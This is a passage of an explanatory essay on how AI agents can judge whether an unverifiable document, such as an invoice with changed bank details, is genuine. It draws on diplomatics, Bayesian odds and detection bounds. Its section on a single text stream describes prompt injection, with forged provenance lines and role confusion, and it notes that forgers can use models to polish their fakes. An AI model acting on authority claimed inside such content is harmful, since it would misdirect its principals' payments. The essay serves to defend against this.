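# How AI agents judge whether a document is genuine when they cannot check it

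## What "genuine" means and what the agent can see

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues) connected to software that can act on what it writes, for example by sending a message, changing a file or starting a payment. Much of an agent's work is reading documents that other people wrote, such as invoices, letters, reports and web pages, and some of these are forgeries. An agent can sometimes check a document by looking up the sender or phoning them. Otherwise, it has to decide from the wording alone whether the document is what it purports to be. Historians, archivists and courts faced this problem long before computers, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

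Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to prepare its payments. The agent receives the text of an invoice for £18,400 from Harrow Fittings, a hinge supplier. The invoice has a date, an order number, a tax number and, near the bottom, new bank details with a request to send all future payments there. The agent has no supplier list, no earlier invoices and nobody to ask. Should it prepare the payment?

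### Three questions about one invoice

That decision combines three questions. The first is whether the invoice is genuine, meaning that Harrow issued it on the date it bears and nobody has altered it since. A forged invoice may be entirely invented, or it may be a real one in which somebody changed only the account number. The second question is whether the invoice's statements are true, which depends on whether the hinges arrived, whether £18,400 is the agreed price and whether the account belongs to Harrow. The third is whether the document has any authority over what the agent does.

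Even a genuine and truthful letter from Harrow has no authority over the furniture maker's accounts. This is easy to overlook, because such a letter feels like something one ought to act on. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds of "principal" for the model to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. A supplier whose invoice turns up during a task is none of these. Its letter is a request, and the furniture maker may well have a rule for such requests, such as phoning the supplier first. An email from the furniture maker's own finance director does carry authority, but only if it is genuine.

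A document can be genuine but false, or forged but accurate. If Harrow's clerk bills for 400 boxes when the van carried 300, the invoice is genuine, but the number in it is wrong. If a Harrow salesman loses an invoice, types a new one from memory, backdates it and copies his manager's signature, the new invoice is forged, though every figure in it may be right. The archival scholar Duranti (1989) gives real examples of both in *Diplomatics*. A birth certificate is still genuine if someone enters the wrong date of birth by accident. Medieval landowners who had lost their charters to fire or war used to make new ones with counterfeit seals and signatures but the same true information, because their rights had no force without a document.

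The furniture maker should worry about an invoice that is this kind of mixture. A competent fraudster copies a real invoice and changes one line, so almost everything in the forgery is true.

### What archivists and historians mean by the words

Diplomatics is the study of how documents are created, what forms they take and how they reach us. It grew out of seventeenth-century quarrels over whether old charters were forgeries. Duranti explains that in diplomatics, a document is "authentic" when it has all the elements meant to give it authenticity, such as the right formulas and the signature of the right official. It is "genuine" when it is truly what it purports to be. A document can be either one without the other, because a forger with a good model can supply every required element and a real chancery could leave one out.

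The distinction between a document's form and its origin matters because an agent can see only the form in the text. For example, it can see that the Harrow invoice has a date, an order number and a tax number, but not who typed them.

Duranti's 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity* uses "authentic" to mean that a record is the document it claims to be, which is what "genuine" had meant six years earlier, and moves "genuine" closer to "truthful". The earlier usage suits the invoice better, so from here on "genuine" means that a document is what it claims to be, whether or not its contents are true.

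The 1995 article also defines a reliable record as one that people can treat as the fact it is evidence of. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how tightly its creation was controlled. The controls cover who may sign, who else has to record the same fact, and where the copies go. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with the same memo emailed straight to an employee. Both are originals, but she would act on the first and verify the information in the second. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable. If Harrow's office raises invoices from memory, proof that an invoice came from Harrow does not make its figure of 300 boxes any more reliable.

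The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity* quotes a remark that tests of authenticity deal with specific claims ("did X author this document?") and not with the open question of who wrote it. The agent therefore only has to judge whether Harrow issued the invoice, not identify the fraudster. Archivists also consider provenance, the record of where a document came from and whose hands it passed through. By Duranti's account, a document in the ancient world owed its authenticity to being kept in a temple or a public archive. People then began to deposit forgeries in the archives, so provenance is only as reliable as the keeper is careful.

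Historians divide the work differently. In *Introduction to the Study of History*, a manual of historical method, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) begin with external criticism, the study of where a document comes from and whether its text has survived intact. They then turn to internal criticism, the study of what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether that belief was justified. Genuineness is therefore a question for external criticism, and truth is mostly a question for internal criticism.

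The names are easy to confuse because the main tool of *external* criticism, according to the manual, is *internal* analysis, which examines the document's handwriting, language and formulas and the facts it mentions. This analysis produces internal evidence, meaning whatever a reader can learn from the text using knowledge they already have. Langlois and Seignobos then supplement and verify the result with outside evidence, such as quotations of the document in other sources. This second step is external verification, meaning any check that goes beyond the text and the reader's memory. The agent with the Harrow invoice can do only the internal analysis.

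### One stream of text

A language model takes in text as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence is the agent's context, and it contains the furniture maker's instructions, the invoice, and any notes the agent has written for itself.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalize this in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Let *s* be the trusted instructions and *u* the untrusted content. The model's input is the two joined end to end, *x* = *s*‖*u*. The same embedding function *E* turns every token into a list of numbers, so the word "pay" gets the same numbers whether it appears in the employer's instructions or in the invoice. An analyst can attach a provenance label *R*, "trusted" or "untrusted", to every position in *x*, but the model computes its output from the embeddings, which do not include *R*.

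In ordinary software, a programmer can pass a command and a piece of data to a database separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. David C makes this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and points out that a language model has no such division inside it and only predicts the next token. Pant and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or leave decisions about payments to a program outside the model.

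Developers try to make up for the missing label by adding markers to the text. Most chat models receive input with tags that mark each part as system instructions, a user message or tool output. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, which wraps every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed block and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. Such markers help, but models don't learn to follow them perfectly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its tag.

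A model can mistake a user's words for part of a document even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a stray remark underneath, and counted how often the remark ended up inside the edited text. With only a line break between the two, this happened in 7.7% of cases for the best model and 66.7% for the worst. In one case, the user's remark about having barely slept appeared in the edited technical question as "After a sleepless night". A blank line didn't significantly help any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20, and reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 19.0% to 2.0%. The experiment tested editing, not forgery, but the models failed at the basic task of tracking who had written a sentence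 when the only clues were its position and wording.

The Harrow invoice might include the line "Issued by Harrow Fittings Ltd, accounts department, and verified by our bank". Harrow or anybody else could have typed those words, and the model would receive the same tokens either way. The same is true of a "From:" line that somebody has pasted in with the message. Even a real tool tag shows only that a tool returned the text, not who wrote the email that the tool fetched.

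People took a document's stated author at face value long before AI agents did. In their manual, Langlois and Seignobos describe how the forger Vrain-Lucas offered a Monsieur Chasles signed autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were real. They point out that forgers naturally supply very precise indications of authorship, so such indications can only create a presumption that a document is genuine. For modern documents the presumption is generally strong, since most invoices that bear a company's name do come from that company, but how strong it should be is a matter of probability. A digital signature is a different kind of evidence, because making one takes a private key that the forger doesn't have, and a program can check the signature against the matching public key. A model that only reads the words "digitally signed" hasn't done that check.

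### What a human examiner would have

Jean Mabillon, the Benedictine whose 1681 treatise founded diplomatics, examined about two hundred documents for their material, ink, language, script, punctuation, abbreviations, formulas, signatures, seals and chancery notes. A model given the same charters as plain text can still see the language, punctuation, formulas and names, but not the parchment, ink, handwriting or seals.

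The losses are similar for modern records. *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records* (Duranti, 1999) lists the components of a record: its medium, its content, its form, the action it belongs to, the people involved, its link to the records before and after it, and the administrative setting in which it was made. The Harrow agent has the content, part of the form, and only the names of the people involved. It has no link to earlier records, which an accounts clerk would check first by pulling out last month's invoice.

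A clerk can also read the email's full headers, which show which servers handled it, and may know that Harrow's bookkeeper always phones before anything changes and never writes "kindly". Most importantly, the clerk can set the invoice aside until tomorrow and phone somebody, while an agent in the middle of a task usually has to produce its next step now.

More skill wouldn't fill these gaps. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that, in court cases, further training on legal texts doesn't help a model determine whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. Likewise, an agent could study every invoice fraud on record and still not know whether Harrow changed banks in March.

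A model's training data also ends at a certain date, called the training cutoff. If another firm bought Harrow after the cutoff, the data contains no record of the purchase. Unless the context includes today's date, the model can only guess how long ago the cutoff was. The cutoff probably makes little difference for a small hinge supplier, whose account number was never in the data. It matters much more for public events, because a model can mistake an event's absence from its training data for a sign that a report of it is false.

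### Written by an AI is not the same as forged

Whether the invoice is genuine depends on who issued it, not on how the words were produced, which is what software for detecting AI-written text estimates. If Harrow's bookkeeper asks a chatbot to draft the letter about the new bank account, then reads it through and sends it, the letter is as genuine as one she typed herself. Managers worked the same way when they dictated letters to secretaries, and diplomatics has separate words for a document's author and its writer. A fraudster can also write a fake letter without using AI.

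AI drafting could still suggest that a document is fake, for instance if a letter is dated 1987. In ordinary business mail today, it does little to distinguish honest senders from dishonest ones, because both use the same tools.

### How far real deployments are from the limiting case

The problem is hardest when an agent has no tools, no provenance and no second source, and must decide using only one text and whatever the model retained from training. Few companies would deliberately run their payments that way. A real accounts agent would normally have the supplier list, from which it could see that the account number is new, but not whether Harrow asked for the change. Some products now routinely record a little provenance. Panthi and colleagues report that the chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, marks longer pastes so that the model can tell them from typed text. Traffic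 between programs has no such record. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol in which one agent's message to another carries entries from a log that the sending agent cannot write to, but this is much further from everyday use.

Without something like that, a chain of agents can drift towards the limiting case without anyone planning it. For example, the first agent opens the email, including its headers, and passes on a summary. The second receives one sentence saying that Harrow Fittings has changed its bank.

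## How much a plausible text can prove

The Harrow invoice looks right and nothing in its wording is odd, which usually counts in its favour. How much it counts depends on how well forgers can imitate invoices, and an agent can't learn that from the invoice itself.

### Odds before and after

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a document is genuine are the probability that it is genuine divided by the probability that it is forged, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The rule is then one multiplication:

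odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the document is genuine, divided by its probability if the document is forged. A ratio above 1 favours genuineness, a ratio below 1 favours forgery, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that of every 1,000 invoices with new bank details, 900 are genuine and 100 are forgeries. All the invoice figures here are invented. The agent checks the letterhead, which in plain text is just the firm's name, address and company number, and we assume it can tell a correct one from a wrong one. Genuine suppliers get their own letterhead right 98% of the time, since a clerk occasionally uses an old template. Crude forgers get it right 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a correct letterhead is therefore 0.98 ÷ 0.20 = 4.9, which raises the odds that the invoice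 is genuine from 9 to 1 to about 44 to 1. Counting gives the same answer, since 882 genuine invoices and 20 forgeries have a correct letterhead.

Skilled forgers copy the letterhead from a real invoice and get it right 98% of the time, as often as the suppliers do. The ratio is then 0.98 ÷ 0.98 = 1, so the letterhead is no evidence and the odds that the invoice is genuine stay at 9 to 1, even if the agent is looking at the same invoice as before. If half the forgers are crude and half are skilled, 59 of the 100 forgeries have a correct letterhead, the ratio is about 1.7, and the odds rise to 15 to 1.

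An agent that reasons "this looks exactly like a real invoice" has estimated only how likely a genuine invoice is to look like this. To get the likelihood ratio, it must divide that by how likely a forged invoice is to look the same, which depends on how well criminals forge invoices. The agent can't learn that from the invoice itself.

### Exposing is easier than confirming

A wrong letterhead is much stronger evidence than a correct one. It appears on 2% of genuine invoices and 80% of crude forgeries, so finding one cuts the odds that an invoice is genuine fortyfold, from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 40. The chance that the invoice is genuine falls from 90% to 18%. A correct letterhead raises the odds slightly less than fivefold.

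The gap widens as forgers take more care. Many tax numbers include a check digit, which a program can calculate from the other digits to catch typing mistakes. Suppose the digit is wrong on one genuine invoice in 1,000 and on one forgery in 20. A wrong digit then multiplies the odds of forgery by 50, and the chance that the invoice is genuine drops from 90% to 15%. A correct digit multiplies the odds that the invoice is genuine by 0.999 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which raises the chance from 90% to only 90.4%. The agent should run the check, because it takes little computation and sometimes catches a forgery, but a pass should barely raise its confidence in the invoice.

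Under the rules of probability, an agent's probability that a document is genuine, averaged over the possible results of any check, must equal its probability before the check. So if a bad result is rare and would lower the probability a lot, a good result is common and can raise it only a little.

Forgers also learn. A forger who hears that agents calculate the check digit will calculate it too, and could easily make fewer mistakes than Harrow's own clerk. A small slip would then be faint evidence that the invoice is genuine, but only until forgers started adding slips on purpose. The ratio for any feature that a forger can see and copy will tend to drift towards 1.

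### Ten correct details from one hand

The invoice has more than a letterhead. It might have ten details that the agent recognises as correct, each 4.9 times as likely in a genuine invoice as in a crude forgery. Multiplying these ratios gives 4.9 to the tenth power, or about 8 million, which would outweigh any reasonable base rate of forgery.

The multiplication is valid only if the details are independent, both among genuine invoices and among forgeries, meaning that getting one detail right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Forgeries break this condition because a forger who gets the letterhead right is probably copying a real Harrow invoice, and so will also have the payment terms, the product codes and the clerk's name.

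Suppose one forger in ten works from a real invoice and copies it as accurately as Harrow would have typed it, while the other nine get each detail right 20% of the time, independently. One correct detail then has a ratio of 3.5, two together have a ratio of 7.3, and three have a ratio of 9.3. More correct details can never raise the ratio above 10, because the first few rule out the careless forgers and further ones only confirm this.

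If a share *s* of forgers copy faithfully, a forger is at least *s* times as likely as Harrow to produce any text that Harrow could write, so no text can have a likelihood ratio above 1/*s* in favor of Harrow. Evidence of forgery has no such limit, because a single detail that Harrow could never have written is enough to show that the invoice is forged.

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction after a prosecutor had multiplied the probabilities of several factors together for the jury. A mathematics instructor had explained the multiplication rule but ignored the dependence between the factors. Several reports that all copy one original are also dependent, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

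### The base rate, and why the document arrived

So far the odds have started at 9 to 1, and that starting point matters at least as much as anything in the text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, then among 10,000 essays it flags 95 AI-written ones and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being AI-written. If half the essays are AI-written, that chance rises to 95%.

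It is often unclear which base rate to use. The furniture maker might count forgeries among all its invoices, among invoices with new bank details, or among invoices with new bank details that arrive late on a Friday and ask for same-day payment. The philosophical article *Real Fakes* discusses a similar problem. Faked videos of politicians' gaffes do not make a video from a friend less trustworthy, so fakes must reduce trust only in videos that are relevantly similar, but *Real Fakes* concedes that it is hard to find a nonarbitrary boundary for relevance. The furniture maker should clearly at least limit the count to invoices with new bank details, because the fraud consists of asking for payment to a different account.

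The agent should also ask why the document reached it. The furniture maker's email filter might already reject every invoice with a wrong letterhead. With an even mix of crude and skilled forgers, 882 genuine invoices and 59 forgeries would get through, all with correct letterheads. The odds that an invoice is genuine are therefore about 15 to 1 before the agent reads it. If the agent then treats the correct letterhead as further evidence that the invoice is genuine, it counts the same evidence twice.

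Fraudsters also choose their targets. If they learn that a company's agent pays whenever a document looks tidy, they will send that company more tidy forgeries. The base rate of forgeries a company receives therefore depends partly on how its own agent behaves.

### The limit on any test that reads only the text

The discussion so far covers only particular features. A capable model might notice patterns that no accounts clerk could name, but a short proof shows that there is still a limit to what it can do.

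Fix everything the agent already knows. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that a genuine document of this kind has exactly the text *x*, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a forged one does. Any test that reads only the text amounts to a set *A* of texts that it flags as forged. Its hit rate is the share of forgeries it flags, which is the sum of *F*(*x*) over *A*. Its false alarm rate is the share of genuine documents it flags, which is the sum of *G*(*x*) over *A*. Therefore

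hit rate − false alarm rate = sum over *A* of (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*))

To make this sum as large as possible, the test should flag every text for which *F*(*x*) is greater than *G*(*x*), and no others. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ × sum over all *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

The half is there because both distributions add up to 1, so the texts that forgers favour and the texts that honest senders favour each account for half of the total difference. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. No test can do better than

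hit rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

If genuine and forged documents are equally common, a test's accuracy is ½ × hit rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate). The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and forged documents. Deciding doubtful cases at random can't beat this, because a randomized test's accuracy is an average of the accuracies of non-random tests. Schnell derives the same result for AI-written text, as a minimum error of (1 − TV)/2, and attributes that error to overlap between the distributions, which no classifier can remove.

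For a test that looks only at the letterhead, the limit works out like this:

| Forgers | Forgeries with a correct letterhead | TV | Best accuracy at equal base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crude | 20% | 0.78 | 89% |
| Half crude, half skilled | 59% | 0.39 | 69.5% |
| All skilled | 98% | 0 | 50% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent detects forgeries when forgeries are rare. If one invoice in ten is forged, an agent that calls every invoice genuine is right 90% of the time but detects no forgeries. The limit on hit rate minus false alarm rate (the share of forgeries flagged minus the share of genuine invoices flagged) applies however common forgeries are.

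Reading the whole invoice usually gives a larger TV than reading only the letterhead, but not always. When a competent fraudster copies a real invoice and changes only the account number, the distributions of genuine and forged invoices can differ only in that number. An agent with no record of Harrow's account has no reason to think one valid number is more likely to be Harrow's than another, so TV for that agent is close to 0, even if the invoice is fifty pages long.

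Processing the text can't increase TV either. If one agent reads the email and passes on one sentence about Harrow's new bank, the second agent's limit is no higher than the first's, and probably much lower.

### One sample or many

Researchers first fought over this argument in the debate about detecting AI-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, stated it in terms of AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random AI text than to a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since a detector's hit rate can exceed neither its false alarm rate plus TV nor 1, adding up the best hit rate over all false alarm rates gives

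AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can reach an AUROC of 0.7. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human texts only if the TV is at least 0.89.

The paper also argued that TV shrinks as language models improve, but its evidence is fairly weak. Nobody can directly measure the distance between real distributions of text, so the team used a toy language and a drastically simplified version of the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The bound doesn't depend on this evidence, because it holds for any two distributions. The paper points out that these could be one person's writing and the output of a model trained to mimic that person, which is close to what forgery means here.

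Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that it only covers a single sample. With *n* independent samples from the same source, the total variation (TV) distance between the two joint distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, as long as the TV for one sample isn't zero. The number of samples needed to tell the sources apart grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV quadruples that number. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

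The reply is convincing in their motivating case, a Twitter account with a long history of posts, but it helps less when an agent has only one invoice and *n* is 1. A long document can serve as many samples if the forger had to invent all of it, because every paragraph is another chance to make a mistake. But the passages of one document depend on each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues' extension of the theorem requires more samples as that dependence grows. The dependence is nearly total when the forger has copied a real invoice.

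The reply does help an agent that has, say, forty emails from one unknown account and good reason to think one person wrote them all. Each email may be only slightly odd, but together they can make a strong case.

### Forgers make mistakes

One objection is that no real forger is perfect, so TV is hardly ever zero. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly argue that an AI model would struggle to match human writing exactly because human writers are so varied.

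The objection is correct. An agent can be certain about a few documents even when TV is small, which is a good reason to read carefully, but this does little to raise its overall accuracy. Suppose that one forgery in 20 contains a blunder that no genuine invoice contains, such as a delivery date of 31 June, and that the other 19 are flawless. TV is then 0.05. The agent can be certain about the forgeries with the blunder, but the other 95% get past it, and its best accuracy at equal base rates is 52.5%.

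The forgeries that pass a letterhead test are also mostly the work of skilled forgers. With the even mix of crude and skilled forgers, the test catches 41 of the 100 forgeries, and skilled forgers made 49 of the 59 it misses. They have presumably also thought hardest about where to send the money.

In practice the agent won't reach the limit, because the limit assumes a test designer who knows both distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) compares judging a single essay to deciding authorship without any known samples of the author's work, which specialists in writing style call verification without enrolment and have long regarded as hard. The designer of an AI detector can at least collect samples of what the AI systems produce. Nobody can request sample forgeries from the people who target furniture makers, and an agent without last month's invoice has no sample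 of Harrow's writing either.

A forger, on the other hand, can practise by pasting a draft into a language model, asking what looks suspicious, and fixing it before sending. Experiments on AI-written text show how effective such polishing can be. Sadasivan and colleagues tested a detector that looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 99.3% of the watermarked passages, but only 9.7% after another model had paraphrased them repeatedly. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves a related bound for one kind of repeated rewriting. The remaining distance between the rewritten text and human text is at most a term that shrinks geometrically as the rewriting continues, plus sampling errors, one of which shrinks with the square root of the number of human texts available to imitate. If something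 similar holds for invoices, a thief who has broken into Harrow's mailbox and can read years of its correspondence will produce a much closer imitation than one who has a single invoice.

### When a forgery is expensive to make

Another reason to believe a long, detailed document was that faking one took a lot of work. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when this kind of effort is informative. In its example, employers can observe applicants' education but not their ability. Less able workers are worth 1 to the employer, and *y* units of education cost them *y*. Abler workers are worth 2, and the same education costs them only *y*/2 because studying comes easier to them. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everybody else. Getting *y*\* units is then worthwhile for the abler workers if *y*\* is below 2, and not worthwhile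 for the others if *y*\* is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in this example teaches them nothing.

This works because studying costs the two groups different amounts. If less able workers could also study at a cost of *y*/2, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. A long internal report used to meet Spence's condition because an insider only had to attach it, while an impostor had to invent it. Forging it also has to take a lot of work compared with what the impostor hopes to gain. In 1990, a week of careful forging would have been worthwhile for an £18,400 payment but not for a prank.

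Language models have made plausible text easier to produce, so its plausibility proves less. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this effect in job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small programming jobs. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports a similar effect in cover letters, which language models improved, especially for weaker applicants, but made less informative. Both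 studies are about judging ability rather than detecting forgery, but the same mechanism applies to forged documents.

A hoax at the start of January 2026 shows what happens to a reader who assumes that forging a document still takes as much work as it once did. A Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at an unnamed food delivery company wrote that it gave its drivers a "desperation score" and kept the well-paid orders from the most desperate ones. The post drew 86,000 upvotes, and Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reported that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility. In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, a reporter for the technology newsletter Platformer describes asking the man for proof. He sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page paper with charts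 and formulas, apparently from an Uber research group and marked "Confidential" on every page.

The reporter admits that the paper fooled him at first. In what he calls his state of wishful thinking, it looked like conclusive evidence that the post was true. It resembled AI papers he had read, and he didn't have the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He adds that for most of his career such a document would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together that it was hard to imagine anyone doing it just to troll a reporter.

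That reasoning used to be sound. Suppose one real whistleblower in ten could supply a paper like that, and only one hoaxer in 1,000 used to send one. The likelihood ratio was then 100. If one hoaxer in ten sends one now, because a chatbot can write it in minutes, the ratio is 1, and the eighteen pages add no evidence to the original post.

The way the paper reached the reporter should have lowered the odds that it was genuine. He had asked for evidence of the allegations, and the paper supported all of them, including a claim about dodging regulators that had no obvious place in a technical description of a scoring system. A real engineering paper would probably have covered one or two of the allegations, while a forger working from the Reddit post would naturally cover them all. When a document arrives in answer to a request, a perfect fit with the request can be evidence that the document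 is fake.

A former engineer at a ride-sharing company found mistakes in the text. He said that companies describe their experiments in narrow documents and don't put sinister plans in writing. AI-text detection was less helpful. According to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, The Verge ran the original post through several detectors and chatbots and got mixed results. Even a unanimous result would only have shown that a machine had drafted the text.

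The reporter uncovered the hoax when he moved from reading the paper to asking questions. Google's Gemini found a watermark in the badge photograph, which showed that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it. He had also asked the hoaxer whether a current or former colleague could help him understand the paper, and the hoaxer answered, "Not really." The hoaxer could have produced another eighteen pages in a few minutes, but a colleague who could hold up under questioning was much harder to produce.

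## Checking a document against itself and against known facts

An agent that can't question the sender can still check whether a document is consistent with itself and with what the agent already knows. The classic example is the exposure of the Donation of Constantine, a supposed decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine, newly baptised and cured of leprosy, gives Pope Sylvester and his successors Rome, the rest of Italy and the western provinces. A forger probably wrote it in the eighth century, some four hundred years after Constantine died. From the ninth century to the fifteenth almost everyone thought it was genuine, and at least ten popes cited it. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery, largely by reading it closely.

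### What Valla found in the text

One of Valla's best arguments needs almost no knowledge of history. In *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine*, which Christopher Coleman translated in 1922, he points out that the decree ranks Constantinople among the four great churches that must obey Rome. Near the end of the decree, Constantine announces that he is going to build a city in his own name near Byzantium. That city is Constantinople, so the decree ranks a city that Constantine has not yet founded. Valla attributes the contradiction to a liar's poor memory.

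Other arguments depend on knowing about the fourth century. In the decree, the imperial diadem is made of gold, but a Roman diadem was a band of cloth. The emperor's nobles include "satraps", a title no Roman official held. The Roman clergy are to become "patricians and consuls", though there were only two consuls at a time. None of this would have looked odd in eighth-century Rome, where "consul" had become the name of a social class. Later scholars used such slips to work out when the forger lived. Coleman's introduction lists phrases typical of the papal office under Paul I, who was pope from 757 to 767.

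Pearse (2001), an amateur, went through Valla's arguments one by one in *The Donation of Constantine* and concluded that their core is still sound. Some of the arguments fail. One relies on another forged document, and the word "satraps", which Valla objects to, might be a copyist's error. Valla also argues that Constantine was not the sort of man to give away half his empire, nor Sylvester the sort to accept it, which Pearse considers a rather subjective appeal to general probability. The best arguments identify something that Constantine's own officials could hardly have written. Emperors sometimes do surprising things, so the argument from character shows only that the gift would have been surprising.

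According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lorenzo Valla*, Valla was working at the court of a king who was fighting the pope. This gave him a motive to examine the decree closely, but it has no bearing on whether Constantinople existed when the decree was supposedly written. Readers who had no reason to doubt the decree had overlooked the contradiction for centuries.

He also knew far more about ancient Rome than the forger did. An agent often won't have that advantage, because a forger who uses a language model can draw on much the same knowledge as the agent. The agent may then have to rely on the forger being careless.

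### Sums and dates that must agree

The simplest checks need only the document. Suppose the Harrow invoice is for £18,400 "including VAT of £3,680". VAT, the British sales tax, is charged at 20%, and £3,680 is 20% of £18,400. But if the £18,400 already includes the tax, the tax should be a sixth of it, or £3,066.67, so somebody has made a mistake.

If an invoice calculates VAT on the wrong figure, it isn't clear that a forger made the mistake. Honest clerks make it too, perhaps as often as forgers do, in which case it is no evidence either way. It is still a good reason not to pay the invoice as it stands, because the sum is wrong. Before an agent counts an inconsistency as a sign of forgery, it should ask who tends to make that kind of mistake. An imperial official might misspell a word but wouldn't give a rank to a city that didn't exist, so the second mistake is better evidence of forgery.

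An agent can also get the facts wrong when it checks a document. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, built a system in which two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge whether a news video is fake. One copy examines the video's images and text, and the other searches the web. The first copy called a real video about President Biden fake because it was dated 29 February 2024. It had reasoned that February 2024 had only 28 days, but 2024 was a leap year. An agent that can run code should use it to answer questions like this.

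### Rules for a type of document

Each type of document has its own rules. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) worked with a system that helps experts spot forged passports, birth certificates and driving licences. It runs "plausibility checks", short programs that each test one rule, such as whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country or whether it is in the future. Engineers had written these checks by hand, and the team wanted language models to write them from plain-language descriptions.

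The team used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenCoder 8B, because the documents were too sensitive to send to an outside company. It first trained them on the system's 109,824 lines of code and on exercises a larger model had made from that code. It then trained them on 35 checks by experts and 100 synthetic ones, and also trained some versions on 100,000 entries about the properties of real documents. In the test, each model had five attempts at each of 20 new checks, and an attempt succeeded only if the program's output exactly matched a reference program's output.

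Without the extra training, neither model ever succeeded. With it, the best versions succeeded in 26% of attempts at the easier checks and 30% at the harder ones. Many failures occurred because a check must first establish whether its rule applies to the document, for instance whether it is a German driving licence from the right years, and the models often got that step wrong. When the team patched this step automatically, the best rates rose to 44% and 50%. The models are small, and the team had them write rules instead of verdicts so that a person could read and correct each short program before anyone relied on it.

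An agent also needs to know when a rule applies to judge how much a violation proves. Suppose that one genuine passport in 1,000 has a weekend issue date, and that a forger picks dates at random, so two in seven fall on a weekend. A weekend date then multiplies the odds of forgery by 286. If the odds that the passport is genuine start at 9 to 1, as before, a weekend date lowers the chance that it is genuine from 90% to 3%, while a weekday date raises it only to about 93%. The same rule is almost worthless for invoices, because accounting software sends them out on Sundays. Even for passports, Schmidberger and colleagues stress that a document can trigger a warning and still be genuine, so the warning only indicates where an expert should look.

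An agent that has only one text cannot apply some of the system's rules. One rule checks whether the document's number is unique in the database. Another fits a line through the numbers and issue dates of all documents of the same type to check whether the number is consistent with the date.

### Facts held in memory

A language model also has a great deal of general knowledge to check a document against. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can judge a claim from memory alone. It compared 18 methods on nine collections of claims, using three small models. Each method gave a single claim, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be true. Some claims came from people and some from language models. One collection covered 25 languages,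 and two concentrated on obscure subjects.

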